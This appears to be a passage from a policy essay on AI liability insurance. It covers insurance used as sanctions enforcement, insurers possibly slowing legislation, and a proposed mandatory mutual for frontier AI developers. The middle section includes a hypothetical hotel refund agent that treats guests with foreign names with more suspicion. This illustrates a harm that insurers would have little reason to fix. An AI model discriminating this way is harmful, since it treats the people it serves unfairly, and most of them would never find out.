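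Governments can also use insurance to enforce policy. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off the insurance that covers spills and collisions for tankers carrying Iranian oil. CSIS explains that nearly all major oil ports demand this insurance, so most of the world's tankers could no longer carry the oil. An insurance mandate for AI developers would need someone to check for coverage as the ports did, perhaps cloud companies that refused to train models for uninsured customers. The largest developers could avoid that check by using their own data centres.

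### How insurance could weaken regulation

Besides lobbying to limit developers' liability, insurers may ask for stricter safety rules, because both reduce the claims they pay. But they have no financial reason to want stricter rules on harms their policies exclude.

Lawmakers may also do less if they think insurers are already handling the problem. Congress debated cybersecurity laws from the mid-1990s into the 2020s but passed only narrow ones. CSIS argues that underwriters' demands largely determined what companies did in the meantime, and that insurance was "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology". But those demands may have made it easier for Congress to put off broader laws. They were also a poor substitute for inspection, because for years insurers seldom checked whether customers met them.

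There is little sign of this in AI so far. California and Illinois passed their laws when most AI insurance policies were small and few frontier developers had much cover. A better test would come if insurers inspected frontier developers closely and a legislature then had to decide whether to fund its own inspectors.

CSIS also acknowledges that insurers are unelected and don't have to consider the public interest beyond their own losses. Suppose the hotel chain's refund agent is more suspicious of guests with foreign names. Few of those guests would know, and fewer would sue, so the insurer would have little reason to demand a fix. A regulator responsible for preventing discrimination could order one even if no guest had complained. State insurance regulators usually wouldn't step in, because they check insurers' finances and treatment of customers and generally don't direct which risks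 insurers cover.

One reply is that a company unhappy with its insurer's rules can switch insurers but not regulators. CSIS's reply is that the alternative is often no rule, or one that is out of date by the time it becomes law. Elected officials also vote on any private code that a legislature adopts.

If the law required developers to join a single mutual, they could not choose another insurer, and the mutual would have much of a regulator's power without its public procedures. The law could require the mutual to publish its safety conditions, explain refusals and let developers appeal to a court or agency. It could also give outsiders a say in the rules, as SB 813 does by including AI safety experts in the state's working groups. The mutual would still need to keep some details secret, because a full description of how developers contain their models would help anyone trying to get around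 those defences.
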